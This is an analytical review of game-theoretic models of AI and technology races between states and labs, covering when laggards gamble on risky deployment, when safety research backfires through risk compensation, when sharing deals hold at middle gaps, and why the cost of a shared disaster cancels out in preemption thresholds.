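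Slow learning changes these figures only slightly. When the chance of moving up a level is 1 percent per period, as in the paper's comparison, the laggard gambles once enmity passes about 0.86. At enmity 0.9, the risk is about 44 percent with a gap and 7 percent in a tie.

### Why the tied states are so careful

In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a tie is the worst case, because a team can overtake an equal rival by giving up a little safety. Here, a tied state that wants to be sure of going first must switch to the strong version, which raises its risk per attempt from 1 percent to 11 percent. At enmity 0.9, switching would lower the state's payoff from −0.49 to −0.57, so it doesn't switch.

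Much of this restraint comes from the model's large steps. If a tied state could guarantee itself the first attempt at no extra risk, its payoff would rise to −0.46. Both states would therefore be tempted by a version that was very slightly stronger and very slightly riskier. Stafford and colleagues say that their discrete levels limit them to comparing a gap with a tie, and that restraint may not require an exact tie. But they don't show what happens when states can trade safety for performance in small amounts, which is what makes close races so dangerous in the other models.

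The steps also affect the laggard. A state at level 1 can be cautious only by waiting, because the model has no option weaker than the weak version. A real laggard might deploy something modest and fairly safe, though it would win less often that way.

### When a gap is worse than a tie

The general result, Proposition 2, uses what Stafford and colleagues call low-tech performance. This is the chance that an attempt with the weak version ends the race at all, or 1 minus the chance that it fails harmlessly. In the example it is 0.13. Since the risks of disaster are held fixed, a higher value means that the weak version succeeds more often. The result depends on enmity multiplied by low-tech performance:

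- At or below twice the partial risk, nobody deploys before mastering the technology, and neither a gap nor a tie carries any risk.
- Between that value and a higher threshold, the laggard waits, and a tie is riskier than a gap.
- Above the higher threshold, the laggard gambles, and a gap is riskier than a tie.

Stafford and colleagues prove this for a low partial risk, an intermediate full risk, and learning that is either slow enough or fast enough. They find the same pattern numerically over a wide range of other values.

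The lower limit comes from the choice facing two tied states. If both wait for mastery, each has an even chance of losing, so each expects −e/2. An attempt with the weak version succeeds with a probability equal to low-tech performance, but carries the partial risk of a disaster. The attempt is worthwhile when low-tech performance times e/2 is greater than the partial risk. In the example, this is true when enmity is above 0.02/0.13, or about 0.15.

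The middle band in the example therefore runs from an enmity of 0.15 to about 0.83, or 0.86 with 1 percent learning. Over most of it, a tie is only slightly riskier than a gap, with a risk of 7.24 percent compared with 7.21 percent. In both cases the states deploy only the weak version at level 2, and having two of them do so mostly makes the race end sooner. The difference is larger only between enmities of 0.15 and about 0.18, where a leader would rather wait for mastery than deploy at all, and the risk with a gap is about half the risk in a tie. For these values, then, catching up adds little danger when enmity is moderate and removes a great deal when enmity is high.

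Greater enmity between rivals can raise the risk but never lower it, whereas the other factors can do either. Stafford and colleagues suggest that if the United States were developing a new weapon, Britain would be unlikely to sacrifice safety to overtake it, but Russia might.

### How the leader responds

A laggard that gambles also gives the leader a reason to hurry, because the leader's own caution can't prevent a disaster the laggard causes. The surest way to prevent it is to win first. Building the strong version of the technology guarantees the leader the first attempt and is more likely to succeed, but it is also more dangerous.

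With the numbers above, the leader does slightly better by staying with the weak version, for a payoff of −0.53, than by hurrying to the strong one, for −0.59. But if the strong version failed harmlessly only 71 percent of the time, so that its chance of success was 18 percent instead of 14, the leader would do slightly better by deploying it, and the chance that the race ends in disaster would rise from 46 to 49 percent. With no gambler behind it, the leader would never deploy the strong version, because relying on that version alone would mean a 38 percent chance of disaster, compared with 8 percent for the weak one.

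Stafford and colleagues compare this with preventive attack in deterrence theory, where a state strikes early because it expects its position to get worse. Each side's haste is a reasonable response to the other's, because the laggard expects to lose and the leader expects the laggard to cause an accident.

### The laggard with no chance

A small loss of capability in the laggard can remove most of the danger. In the example, suppose the weak version fails harmlessly 88.5 percent of the time, so that the laggard's chance of success per attempt falls from 2 percent to 0.5 percent. It would then gamble only at an enmity above 0.10/0.105, or about 0.95. At an enmity of 0.9 it stays out, and the risk drops from 46 percent to about 9 percent.

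For this reason, Stafford and colleagues find that the overall risk is often lowest when the laggard has little chance of success even if it cuts corners. The race becomes more dangerous as this laggard begins to catch up. If enmity is high, the race becomes safer again when the laggard draws level.

They illustrate this with runners near the end of a race. Two runners who are level are unlikely to cheat if officials may well catch them, because each can still win honestly. A runner far behind gives up. One who is only somewhat behind can still win, but only by taking a shortcut. The analogy fits because the runner who is somewhat behind weighs the penalty for cheating against otherwise certain defeat, just as the laggard in the model weighs a disaster against its rival's victory. It leaves out the shared harm, though, because officials disqualify only the runner who cheats.

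### When safer technology makes the race more dangerous

The other main result concerns safety research. Risk compensation is the tendency to take more risk when an activity becomes safer. Stafford and colleagues distinguish it from moral hazard, in which people take more risk because somebody else will bear the harm. With risk compensation, people take more risk because the harm has become less likely, though it would still fall on the same people as before.

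In the model, reducing the risk of full deployment can lead states to deploy their most powerful version when they would otherwise have used a weaker one or waited. Proposition 1 describes this effect for tied states when the partial risk is low and low-tech performance is in an intermediate range. As the full risk rises from a low level, the overall risk rises with it up to a threshold, then drops suddenly to a lower, constant level because the states stop deploying their strongest version. Making that version safer can therefore raise the overall risk by leading the states to deploy it again.

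Stafford and colleagues also show the effect in a race that starts with a gap. In their example, enmity is 0.3, the partial risk is 5 percent, and each state has a 25 percent chance of learning in each period. The weak version fails harmlessly 50 percent of the time, and the strong version 5 percent of the time. The states' behaviour changes when the full risk is about 17 percent and again at about 20 percent. The last column here is calculated from the paper's rules.

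| Full risk | What the states do | Overall risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 16% | Both always deploy fully | 17% |
| 19% | The laggard waits and the leader deploys partially; both deploy fully if they tie | 10% |
| 25% | Both wait; they deploy partially if they tie | 4% |

Suppose engineers cut the full risk from 25 to 16 percent. Each use of the strongest version is now more than a third safer, but the chance that the race ends in disaster has roughly quadrupled. Even if further work of the same kind made the strongest version almost as safe as the weak one, at 5 percent, the overall risk would be slightly above 5 percent, still higher than at the start.

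One change in the table looks odd. Above 20 percent the leader stops deploying even the weak version, although its risk is the same as before. The leader has changed its mind about what happens if the laggard catches up. It now expects both states to be careful in a tie, so it has less to fear from waiting. (This is also a case in which a tie is clearly the riskier position, with an overall risk of about 9 percent compared with 4 percent for the gap.)

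Higher enmity makes the same safety research useful. At enmity 0.6, under the same rules, the two changes in behaviour happen at full risks of about 30 and 34 percent. Cutting the full risk from 25 to 16 percent then doesn't change the states' choices, because they were already deploying their strongest versions, and the overall risk falls from about 27 to 17 percent. But safety research is most likely to backfire when rivals are being careful, which is also when sharing it seems easiest.

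*Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance*, from Modeling Cooperation, presents a related model of competing AI companies, developed by three of the same researchers and two colleagues. In that model, competition can cancel the whole benefit of a safety breakthrough. A complete reversal, in which the breakthrough increases risk, occurs only if the improvement applies at every level of performance and a particular formula determines the winner. Modeling Cooperation calls that outcome "highly unlikely to apply in practice". In both models, safety work is most reliable when companies already push performance as far as they can, because they then have no room to compensate by pushing further.

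The forum post *Notes on risk compensation* shows that a reversal doesn't even require a rival. A single laboratory chooses a level of capability C, and outsiders provide an amount of safety work S. The probability of avoiding catastrophe is exp(−C/S). If the laboratory values survival without its system at k and each unit of capability at 1, it maximises

(C + k) · exp(−C/S),

which gives C = S − k when S is greater than k. The probability of survival is then exp(−1 + k/S), which falls as S rises. With k = 1, doubling the safety work from 2 to 4 raises the chosen capability from 1 to 3 and cuts the chance of survival from 61 to 47 percent. If S is below 1, the laboratory deploys nothing dangerous and survival is certain.

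This result depends on the assumption that more capability is always worth having. Once there is little left to gain from recklessness, further safety work does reduce accidents. Hardly anyone would fly if airliners crashed as often as the Wright brothers' prototypes, so early safety improvements led to more crashes by making flying popular. Later improvements made each flight much safer. Studies of safety improvements have usually found some benefit, so *Notes on risk compensation* concludes that people probably offset only part of the benefit in most cases. Racing is a likely exception. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that drivers offset most of the gains from safer cars, but the evidence for a large effect seems especially strong in the American motor-racing series NASCAR, where driving slightly faster can decide who wins.

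In Gan's model of three AI labs, faster racing also cancels part of the benefit of better safety research. If safety research becomes 25 percent more productive, the risk at the original speed falls from 75 to 63 percent. The labs respond by raising the share of their computing power that goes to capability research from 50 to 61 percent, which brings the risk back up to 66 percent. Across the improvements that Gan tests, faster racing cancels 26 to 34 percent of the reduction in risk. But the labs also speed up when safety research becomes less productive. If its productivity falls to three quarters of the original level, they race as fast as they can, and the risk reaches 89 percent. Fudenberg and Koh find that racing remains an equilibrium even when safety progress is almost as fast as the maximum speed of development.

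A partial loss is therefore usually the more likely result, but a total reversal is possible and worth checking for. The clearest candidates for a reversal are technologies that states could already use but have held back. Stafford and colleagues give the example of fully autonomous weapons, which major military powers have avoided for fear of killing civilians or escalating a crisis by mistake. A modest safety improvement might persuade governments that these weapons are safe enough, even though substantial risks remain. Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers sometimes wait to share such work until it can greatly reduce the danger, or concentrate on making a less powerful alternative safer so that states prefer it.

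### Changing the assumptions

Stafford and colleagues test their results in three variations of the model.

The first is the version described earlier, in which a disaster harms only the state that causes it. Both propositions still hold there.

In the second variant of the model, no level of knowledge is completely safe, and a state at level 3 that deploys its strongest version runs the same risk of disaster as states at lower levels deploying theirs. The promise of perfect safety at level 3 is a strong incentive to wait in the original model, but the results are largely the same without it. The variant also allows a comparison between gaps of different sizes. A large gap is more dangerous than a small gap or a tie when enmity and low-tech performance are both high, but it is the safest of the three when either is low.

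The third variation adds more racers. With three, the safest arrangement is one leader and two laggards when enmity or low-tech performance is fairly low, and a three-way tie when both are high. In between, it can be two leaders and one laggard. But Stafford and colleagues suspect that extra rivals raise the risk if states can easily steal each other's secrets. Two equal powers may hold back because each has a good chance of being first to a safe version, and that chance shrinks as more competitors join.

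Theft of secrets can reduce the danger by letting a frustrated laggard catch up, which makes it more careful, or increase the danger by turning a hopeless laggard into a capable one. A state with a temporary lead may take more risks while the lead lasts.

Stafford and colleagues mention that other countries could help the laggard catch up, or help the leader get so far ahead that the laggard gives up, but they warn against reading the model as general advice to adjust gaps. Reducing enmity, or using rewards and penalties to keep both sides from deploying, may work better. The worked example supports that caution, because a change of 1.5 percentage points in the laggard's chance of success can move the risk from 46 to 9 percent. An outsider would need to know the laggard's abilities very precisely to push the gap in the right direction.

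### A fixed pace and an open finish

By the paper's own account, its most important assumption is that either state may succeed at any time, and that a laggard's attempt is no less likely to work because its rival knows more, unless the rival succeeds first. Without this, the laggard would have no chance of success to gamble on. The assumption suits a technology for which one lucky deployment brings a decisive advantage. It is much less suitable when the leader can defend itself against the laggard's weaker version, or when success takes a long series of advances. Stafford and colleagues expect that a race would go quite differently if it ended once one side was far enough ahead. They expect effort and corner-cutting in such a race to peak around the point at which the laggard is about to give up.

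In the model, the pace of research is also fixed, and research is free. A state that falls behind can't speed up, so it can improve its chances quickly only by deploying something dangerous. A real government might spend more or poach scientists. If research were expensive, a state might also deploy early just to end an exhausting competition. Stafford and colleagues think this would be rare, since governments can usually put their money into other sources of strength.

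The assumption that research is free and moves at a fixed pace also rules out some ways of avoiding the danger. A laggard in this model can decline to deploy, but it can't stop learning in exchange for something, and a leader can't share what it knows. At enmity 0.9 the leader would want to share, because it gets −0.49 against an equal but −0.53 against a laggard that gambles.

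## The view that rivals can avoid a race only at a middle gap

In Stafford and Trager's model, the laggard can agree to stop its own research in exchange for some of the leader's older discoveries. *Safety Not Guaranteed* leaves out this kind of trade. No outside party enforces the technology-sharing deal, so it lasts only if each side always does better by keeping it than by breaking it.

A laggard close behind the leader may prefer to take its chances in a race, and a leader far ahead may see little reason to keep sharing. So when the rewards of coming first are high, rivals can reach a deal only if the gap between them is neither small nor large. Stafford and Trager call this the Goldilocks effect.

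Their paper is a preliminary draft from July 2022. The Centre for the Governance of AI still gives that date in its publication list, *International institutions and agreements*, and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Robert Trager* page lists no later version.

### The rules

Two states do research on AI, and the gap G is the number of discoveries by which the leader is ahead. Each period runs as follows:

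1. Each state decides whether to do research, which costs 1.
2. A state that does research makes a discovery with probability ν. It also has a separate chance φ of causing a failure, which costs each state λ. One state's research therefore costs each side λφ in expected failures.
3. A discovery that neither state had made before is the breakthrough with probability θ. If it is, the race ends.
4. Otherwise, the state that is ahead may pass on any number of the discoveries that its rival lacks.

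Each discovery yields a total of α in every later period. If only one state has the discovery, that state gets all of α. Once both have it, each gets α/2, so when the laggard acquires one of the leader's discoveries, α/2 per period moves from the leader to the laggard. After the breakthrough, the winner gains τ in every period and the other state loses κ. A payoff one period away is worth δ times the same payoff today.

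Because θ never changes, a long wait doesn't mean the breakthrough is near. The laggard can't make the breakthrough until it catches up, because until then it is only rediscovering what the leader already knows. Each rediscovery still risks a failure. A discovery that the leader shares carries no such risk, because the leader has already tested it.

Failures in this model are recurring losses that don't end the race, whereas in *Safety Not Guaranteed* a single disaster ends everything. A state in this model can do research or stop, but it can't choose how carefully to do the research.

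Most of the results depend on α, the income that an ordinary discovery brings in every period. The earlier models have no such income. Stafford and Trager point out that an almost finished atomic bomb is worth very little, whereas partial progress in AI is useful immediately, for purposes from defence to grading homework. This income gives the leader something to share, and it gives a laggard a reason to continue its research even when it has no hope of winning.

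### Racing and the deal

Suppose first that neither state takes account of what the other did in the past. In one possible equilibrium, a perpetual race, both states do research until one makes the breakthrough, however far apart they are. In another, a limited race, a state drops out for good once it falls far enough behind. In a third, neither state does research. At least one of these equilibria exists for any values of the model's parameters.

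The deal becomes possible when the states can respond to past behaviour. The laggard does no research, and after each discovery that isn't the breakthrough, the leader shares one older discovery with it, which keeps the gap constant. A grim trigger enforces the deal: if the leader ever fails to share or the laggard ever does research, both go back to racing or dropping out as they would have without a deal.

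The laggard gets a steady supply of the leader's discoveries without paying for research, and the leader is certain to make the breakthrough. Both suffer fewer failures. Stafford and Trager suggest that in practice the leader could hand over all its research up to a certain date, or disclose particular milestones on a schedule.

The deal doesn't slow the leader. With the numbers used below, the breakthrough arrives after 25 periods on average, the same as if a hopeless laggard were racing behind. The deal helps by ending the laggard's duplicate research and the accidents it causes. The model counts only the two states' interests. Stafford and Trager write that for the most dangerous technologies, a total ban on some research might be better for humanity than a deal.

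### When the gap is very large

Consider a laggard so far behind that it has practically no chance of winning. Research costs it 1 plus λφ in expected failures. With probability ν it makes a discovery worth α/2 in every later period, and today's value of that stream is δα/(2(1 − δ)). It therefore continues its research if

νδα/(2(1 − δ)) > 1 + λφ, which simplifies to α > 2(1 + λφ)(1 − δ)/(δν).

If α is below this value, which can be called the laggard's threshold, the laggard gives up and the leader need not share anything.

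Suppose α is high enough that only a deal would stop the laggard from starting its own research. A leader far ahead could break the deal by withholding one discovery, and would then keep α/2 per period that would otherwise have gone to the laggard. But the laggard would then start its own research, and the resulting failures would reduce the leader's payoff by λφ per period.

The laggard will also make discoveries of its own, which reduce the leader's income just as sharing would. Up to and including the breakthrough, the leader makes 1/θ discoveries on average, and under the deal it shares all but the last. A racing laggard makes 1/θ in the same time, one more than it would have received. By the end of the race it has, on average, made up for the discovery that the leader withheld. The leader's gain of α/2 and its loss of λφ therefore last equally long, and it breaks the deal if

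α/2 > λφ, or α > 2λφ.

This is the leader's threshold. Neither threshold depends on the prize or the loser's cost, because the winner is certain when the gap is very large.

Stafford and Trager map the outcomes at very large gaps for δ = 0.95 and ν = 0.25. By the formulas above, if the expected cost of failures λφ is 0.5, the laggard's threshold for α is about 0.63 and the leader's is 1. If α is below 0.63, the laggard gives up without a deal. If α is between 0.63 and 1, the laggard would race forever, but the leader prevents this by sharing. If α is above 1, both race. If λφ is below about 0.27, the leader's threshold is lower than the laggard's, and there is no value of α at which sharing prevents a race.

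Stafford and Trager use the term "hopeless-laggard effect" for cases in which a large enough gap prevents a race, with or without sharing. Under their Proposition 1, the effect occurs if and only if α is at or below a critical value, α*. This value is the higher of the two thresholds.

A long lead therefore reliably prevents a race only if ordinary discoveries are worth little compared with the cost of finding them or the harm from failures. If discoveries pay well, the laggard continues its research for the income. The leader has nothing to fear from the laggard except accidents, so it prefers to keep its own discoveries to itself.

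### A case in which only one gap works

In Stafford and Trager's illustration of the middle-gap result, research brings a discovery 40 percent of the time (ν = 0.4), and each discovery has a 10 percent chance of being the breakthrough (θ = 0.1). Expected failures from one state's research lower each side's payoff by 0.25 per period (λφ), and a discovery yields 0.9 per period (α). After the breakthrough, the winner gains 1 per period (τ) and the loser's payoff falls by 4 (κ). The discount factor δ is 0.95. With these values, the laggard's threshold is about 0.33 and the leader's is 0.5. Since α is above both, a very large gap can't prevent the race.

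The values below are recomputed from the paper's rules and exclude income from knowledge the states already have. The deal is worth the same to the laggard at every gap, because it keeps the gap constant. In each period, the laggard loses 0.25 from the leader's failures. There is a 4 percent chance of the breakthrough, after which the laggard pays 4 per period forever. Those payments are worth 76 when the breakthrough happens, so the expected loss is 3.04. There is also a 36 percent chance that the leader makes an ordinary discovery and shares an older one worth 8.55 to the laggard, an expected gain of 3.08. The total is about −0.21 per period, or −2.41 over the life of the deal.

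Racing is worth less to the laggard as the gap widens. With no chance of catching up, the race would be worth −12.73 to the laggard. The chance of catching up adds 14.38 at a gap of 1, 8.08 at 2 and 4.54 at 3.

| Gap | Laggard: deal | Laggard: race | Leader: deal | Leader: race | Leader's gain from sharing after a discovery | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2.41 | 1.65 | 37.18 | 20.58 | 3.27 | Laggard refuses |
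| 2 | −2.41 | −4.65 | 37.18 | 24.91 | 0.84 | Deal holds |
| 3 | −2.41 | −8.19 | 37.18 | 27.34 | −0.52 | Leader would break the deal |

The column on sharing shows the difference in value between sharing and withholding, measured at the start of the next period, for a leader that has just made an ordinary discovery and must decide whether to pass on an older one. If the leader shares, it gets a deal worth 37.18 but loses 0.45 per period forever, or 9 in total, which leaves it with 28.18. If it withholds, a race begins with the gap one discovery wider. From a gap of 2, 3 or 4, that race is worth 24.91, 27.34 or 28.71 to the leader.

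If the laggard could never overtake the leader, the leader would get 30.45 from racing, which is 2.27 more than it gets from sharing. The risk of being overtaken reduces the leader's payoff from racing by about 5.5 if the race starts at a gap of 2, 3.1 at a gap of 3, and 1.7 at a gap of 4. The leader shares as long as this reduction is more than 2.27, which it is at gaps of 2 and 3 but not at 4.

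So the deal holds only at a gap of 2, as Stafford and Trager also find. For other values, they report, the middle range can include more than one gap. Changing only the income from a discovery shows how the range shrinks:

| Income per discovery, α | Gaps at which the deal holds |
|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2 and all larger gaps |
| 0.6 | 2 to 5 |
| 0.7 | 2 and 3 |
| 0.9 | 2 |
| 1.1 | None |

When α is 0.4, it is still below the leader's threshold, so the leader can be trusted at any distance from the rival. As α rises, the leader loses more by sharing, so sharing is worthwhile only if the rival is closer. When α is above about 1.03, a rival close enough to make the leader share is too close to accept the deal.

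### Too close and too far

The deal fails for different reasons on the two sides of the middle range. At a gap of 1, the laggard prefers to race because racing leaves it 4.06 better off than the deal would, while the leader ends up 16.60 worse off. The leader would keep the deal, but it can't persuade the laggard to accept.

At a gap of 3, before any new discovery, both sides prefer the deal to an immediate race, the leader by 9.84 and the laggard by 5.78. They race anyway, because the leader can't be trusted to share its next discovery. The leader loses nothing from the laggard's restraint while it waits for that discovery. Once the leader makes it, its lead grows to 4, and the race it would start by withholding is more attractive to it than the race it wanted to avoid at a gap of 3. The laggard can foresee this, so it never stops its research.

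A race beyond the middle range is therefore worse for both rivals, while a race at a smaller gap is worse only for the leader. The two cases also need different remedies. A close laggard has to be offered more, whereas a distant leader needs some way to bind itself. (Whether payments could do either job, and whether a deal survives hidden research, are questions about keeping deals in general, as is the comparison with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.)

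This nearly reverses the usual argument for a long national lead. In Armstrong and colleagues' formula, each increase in the gap makes the leader safer until it reaches full safety. Here, if the leader moves from two discoveries ahead to three, the rivals abandon a deal that was worth keeping, and the number of states causing accidents doubles. The leader still regrets the race, though less than it would have at a smaller gap.

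### Why higher stakes can help

In the worked case, lowering the loser's cost κ from 4 to 1 makes cooperation impossible at every gap, although one might expect rivals to cooperate more easily when less is at stake.

The laggard would accept the deal. Losing is now so mild that the deal is worth 23.50 to it, compared with 21.04 for racing at a gap of 1 and less for racing at larger gaps. But the leader no longer has a reason to share its discoveries. The deal is still worth 37.18 to it, since it never loses under the deal, but the race is now much less of a threat. At a gap of 1, withholding a discovery and starting a race is worth 29.42 to the leader, while sharing it is still worth 28.18. At larger gaps, withholding is worth even more.

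High stakes make the leader cooperate because they make the punishment severe. They also give the laggard a stronger reason to race, but its chance of winning shrinks as the gap grows, so once the gap is wide enough it will accept the deal even if losing would be very bad for it. Stafford and Trager conclude that when the stakes are high enough, there must be some gaps at which the leader will share and the laggard will accept.

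The next table changes only κ and keeps the other numbers from the worked case, including α = 0.9.

| Loser's cost per period, κ | Leader shares at gaps | Laggard accepts at gaps | Deal holds at gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | All | None |
| 2 | 1 | All | 1 |
| 2.5 | 1 | 2 and above | None |
| 4 | 1 and 2 | 2 and above | 2 |
| 5.5 | 1 to 3 | 2 and above | 2 and 3 |
| 8 | 1 to 3 | 3 and above | 3 |

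Higher stakes shift the middle range towards larger gaps, which helps some pairs of rivals avoid a race but makes others more likely to race. Two states with a gap of 2 can keep a deal when κ is 4 but not when it is 8, because the laggard would then rather race. Two states with a gap of 3 can keep a deal when κ is 8 but not when it is 4. An agreement can therefore fail if the rivals come to believe that the breakthrough matters more than they thought, even if the gap between them hasn't changed.

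The row at 2.5 is empty because the gap is counted in whole discoveries. If the same formulas are applied to fractions of a discovery, the leader would share at gaps up to about 1.6, and the laggard would accept at gaps of about 1.1 or more. Stafford and Trager find deals at a gap of 1 when the stakes are in a middle range, but they warn that this result may also depend on counting in whole numbers. They suspect that if knowledge levels were continuous, the laggard might always refuse at gaps close enough to zero.

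*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite result about stakes, using a one-shot model. Two states each decide once whether to race towards superintelligence or pause. Superintelligence here means AI far better than humans at nearly all economically relevant work. A state that races and wins has a 15 percent chance of causing a catastrophe for both. The gap between the states combines computing power, research progress, national income and other advantages. A "winner's advantage", from 0 to 1, measures how much worse it is to lose than to win if there is no catastrophe.

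Roussel and colleagues find that a larger winner's advantage makes a mutual pause harder to sustain. In their model, nobody can punish a state that races, so a larger prize only increases the temptation to race. The leader in Stafford and Trager's model faces the same temptation, but it also faces the race that follows a breach. Higher stakes can therefore help only if the two sides can watch each other, respond, and offer something in exchange for restraint.

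The two models agree that both rivals are likely to race when they are nearly equal. At larger gaps, Roussel and colleagues find a region where the leader pauses because it fears a catastrophe and can probably still win, while the laggard races because it sees a small chance of overtaking. Their model includes no deal that could persuade the laggard to pause too, so they find no middle range like Stafford and Trager's.

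### How general the result is

Stafford and Trager's Proposition 2 gives four conditions that are together sufficient for the middle-gap result:

- The chance of a discovery in each period, ν, is high enough.
- The income from a discovery, α, is in a middle range whose lower end is at least α*.
- The chance that any given discovery is the breakthrough, θ, is low enough.
- The stakes of the breakthrough, τ + κ, are high enough.

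The deal is then an equilibrium only when the gap falls within a certain range. Outside that range, both states race until the breakthrough.

The worked case shows why the condition on θ is needed. The leader never shares its last discovery, so a laggard in the deal expects one fewer discovery than if it raced. For a laggard very far behind, this lowers its payoff by 0.34 per period, while the deal's savings on research and failures raise it by 1.25. If θ were above about 0.37 instead of 0.1, the last discovery would come so soon that the laggard would refuse the deal at every gap.

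The pace of discovery affects the laggard's threshold. If ν were 0.1 instead of 0.4, the threshold would rise from 0.33 to 1.32. A distant laggard would then give up at most of the incomes considered above, and a large gap would again be enough to prevent a race.

Stafford and Trager prove Proposition 1 in an appendix, but they derive Proposition 2 partly from that proof and partly from numerical computation. The proof covers what happens at very large gaps. They rely on the computations to show that the two sides' acceptable gaps overlap in the middle whenever ν and the stakes are "high enough" and θ is "low enough". Proposition 2 gives no formula for these thresholds, so anyone applying it to a real technology would have to estimate all the model's parameters and solve it again.

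### If the terms of the deal can change

The result also assumes an exchange rate of one old discovery for each new one. Stafford and Trager acknowledge that other ways of sharing may be preferable, and under their rules the leader can share any amount. Other terms matter a great deal when the gap is beyond the middle range.

In the worked case at a gap of 3, the laggard would get −8.19 from racing and −2.41 from the deal, so it would accept a considerably worse deal. Suppose the two states agree that a public lottery will excuse the leader from sharing after one ordinary discovery in ten, on average. By the paper's rules, the deal is then worth 40.68 to the leader and −5.91 to the laggard, which is still better for the laggard than racing at a gap of 3 or more. Whenever the leader has to share, it does better by sharing than by withholding, by at least 1.2, no matter how far ahead it is.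 The deal therefore holds at a gap of 3 and at every larger gap if the leader shares slightly less often.

The one-for-one deal fails at large gaps because of how it divides the savings. When the laggard stops its research, the two sides together save 1.50 per period, the research cost of 1 plus two losses of 0.25 from failures. At a very large gap, one-for-one sharing gives most of this to the laggard, and the leader's part is too small to keep it from breaking the deal. Letting the leader keep a few more discoveries gives it a larger part of the savings. With the best fixed chance of sharing, a leader very far ahead would keep the deal as long as α was below about 1.7, compared with 0.5 under one-for-one sharing.

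The leader could also close part of the gap itself. At a gap of 3, if it has not just made a discovery, it can give one away and begin the ordinary deal at a gap of 2. It loses 9 by doing so, which leaves it with 28.18, compared with 27.34 from a race. The laggard gains much more. At a gap of 4, the leader would have to give away two discoveries, and it would do better to race.

These calculations use one set of numbers and assume that both sides can agree on a lottery or recognise a gift as the start of a deal. But they show that Proposition 1's "only if" holds for the kind of deal Stafford and Trager study, not for every deal their rules allow. The lower end of the middle range is harder to shift by sharing, because a laggard one discovery behind wants more than the standard deal offers, and a leader that regularly passed on more than one discovery at a time would soon lose its lead. The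 finding that a very close laggard resists a deal is therefore better supported than the finding that a distant leader can't be trusted.

### Restraint between equals without a deal

Fudenberg and Koh also model rivals who can watch and respond to each other, but their firms find restraint easiest when they are level, which is where Stafford and Trager's laggard is most determined to race. One reason for the difference is that Fudenberg and Koh's firms never reach a decisive breakthrough. Each firm earns profits continuously, and these rise with its own capability and fall by a smaller amount as its rival's capability grows. In Stafford and Trager's model, a laggard one discovery behind is close to a prize that it can win only once.

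They also differ on whether a follower's research is dangerous. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, only the most advanced firm creates risk, so a follower adds none until it takes the lead. Development also has no direct cost, so the follower has every reason to catch up, and the leader can't reduce the danger by persuading it to stop. Firms that are level can hold back without receiving anything from each other, because whichever moves first exposes both to a disaster.

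In Stafford and Trager's model, a laggard's research is as likely to cause a failure as the leader's, even when the laggard is repeating work the leader finished long ago. This assumption fits a laggard that works in secret and has to learn from its own accidents. Fudenberg and Koh's assumption fits better if followers can copy methods whose faults the leader has already found and fixed. In that case, much of what a sharing deal would achieve has already happened, so the leader has less reason to offer one.

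## Whether a greater shared danger makes rivals stop

Tan argues that a great shared danger won't stop a technology race by itself, because a disaster would hurt the side that waits as much as the side that deploys. This contradicts the common expectation that enough danger will stop a race, whatever the gap between the rivals. Fudenberg and Koh find that enough danger does restrain rivals who can see and respond to each other's moves. They disagree with Tan mainly because they make different assumptions about what happens after one side holds back.

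### How the cost of a disaster cancels out

In Tan's model, revised in May 2026, two states can each deploy a new technology worth V. The first to deploy pays an investment cost of I. With probability p the technology is safe, and the other side then gets a share S of its value. Otherwise it causes a disaster that costs each side D. The payoffs are:

- for deploying first, (1 − S)pV − (1 − p)D − I
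- for waiting while the other side deploys, SpV − (1 − p)D

Both payoffs contain the same expected loss from disaster, (1 − p)D, so it drops out when a state compares them. Deploying first is better than coming second once V is above

I / ((1 − 2S)p).

Tan calls this the preemption threshold, and D does not appear in it. The cost of a disaster matters only if a state asks whether deployment is worth more than nothing. That is true when V is above the survival threshold,

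(I + (1 − p)D) / ((1 − S)p).

Suppose the winner takes everything (S = 0), the technology has an even chance of being safe (p = 0.5), the investment is 10 and each side loses 100 in a disaster. The rivals then deploy once the technology is worth 20, although deploying first has a positive expected return only above 120. At a value of 60, for instance, a state that deploys first expects to lose 30. It deploys anyway because it expects to lose 50 if it waits and its rival deploys.

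| Cost of disaster to each side | Rivals deploy above | Deployment pays the deployer above | Deployment pays the two sides together above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 100 | 20 | 120 | 220 |
| 200 | 20 | 220 | 420 |
| 1,000 | 20 | 1,020 | 2,020 |

Tan calls the range between the first two thresholds the "suicide region". It runs from 20 to 120 in the example, and it widens as disasters become more costly. (Tan's Proposition 3 has the subtraction the wrong way round. The width that grows with the cost of a disaster is the survival threshold minus the preemption threshold.)

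The size of the disaster cancels out completely, but its probability still matters a little, because a technology that is more likely to fail is less likely to bring the prize. If the chance of safety falls from 50 to 25 percent, the preemption threshold rises from 20 to 40. The survival threshold rises much further, from 120 to 340, so the suicide region widens here too.

Tan concludes that a limited accident, or "warning shot", would not stop a race if it only convinced the rivals that a full disaster would be worse than they had thought. The same formulas imply that an accident would delay deployment somewhat if it convinced them that disaster was more likely.

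If the problem is that both sides bear the harm equally, one remedy is a penalty that only the deployer pays. Tan proposes that developers deposit money in advance and forfeit it if they deploy without a safety certificate. In the example, a liability of 200 raises the preemption threshold to 220, the point at which deployment benefits the two sides combined. Tan's formula applies the liability only when the technology turns out to be unsafe. If developers forfeited the money for any uncertified deployment, as the proposal describes, 100 would be enough. Neither version could cover the damage from a global catastrophe, and Tan accepts that the idea suits survivable accidents better. Sharing the prize also works, but the loser would have to receive about 45 percent of it to close the suicide region.

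### A rival that thinks itself safer

The harm from a disaster, D, no longer cancels out if a state thinks its own technology is safer than its rival's. The state then has an added reason to deploy first, which is to keep the more dangerous version from being deployed. Tan calls this the "saviour premium", and it equals D times the difference between the two technologies' chances of being safe.

Suppose a state gives its own technology a 50 percent chance of being safe and its rival's 45 percent. With a disaster cost of 100, the premium is 5, and the preemption threshold falls from 20 to 10. If the cost is 200, the threshold falls to zero, and the state would deploy a technology with no economic value just to preempt its rival. In this case, a greater danger speeds up deployment. If both states think this way, both hurry, even though at least one of them must be wrong about whose technology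 is safer.

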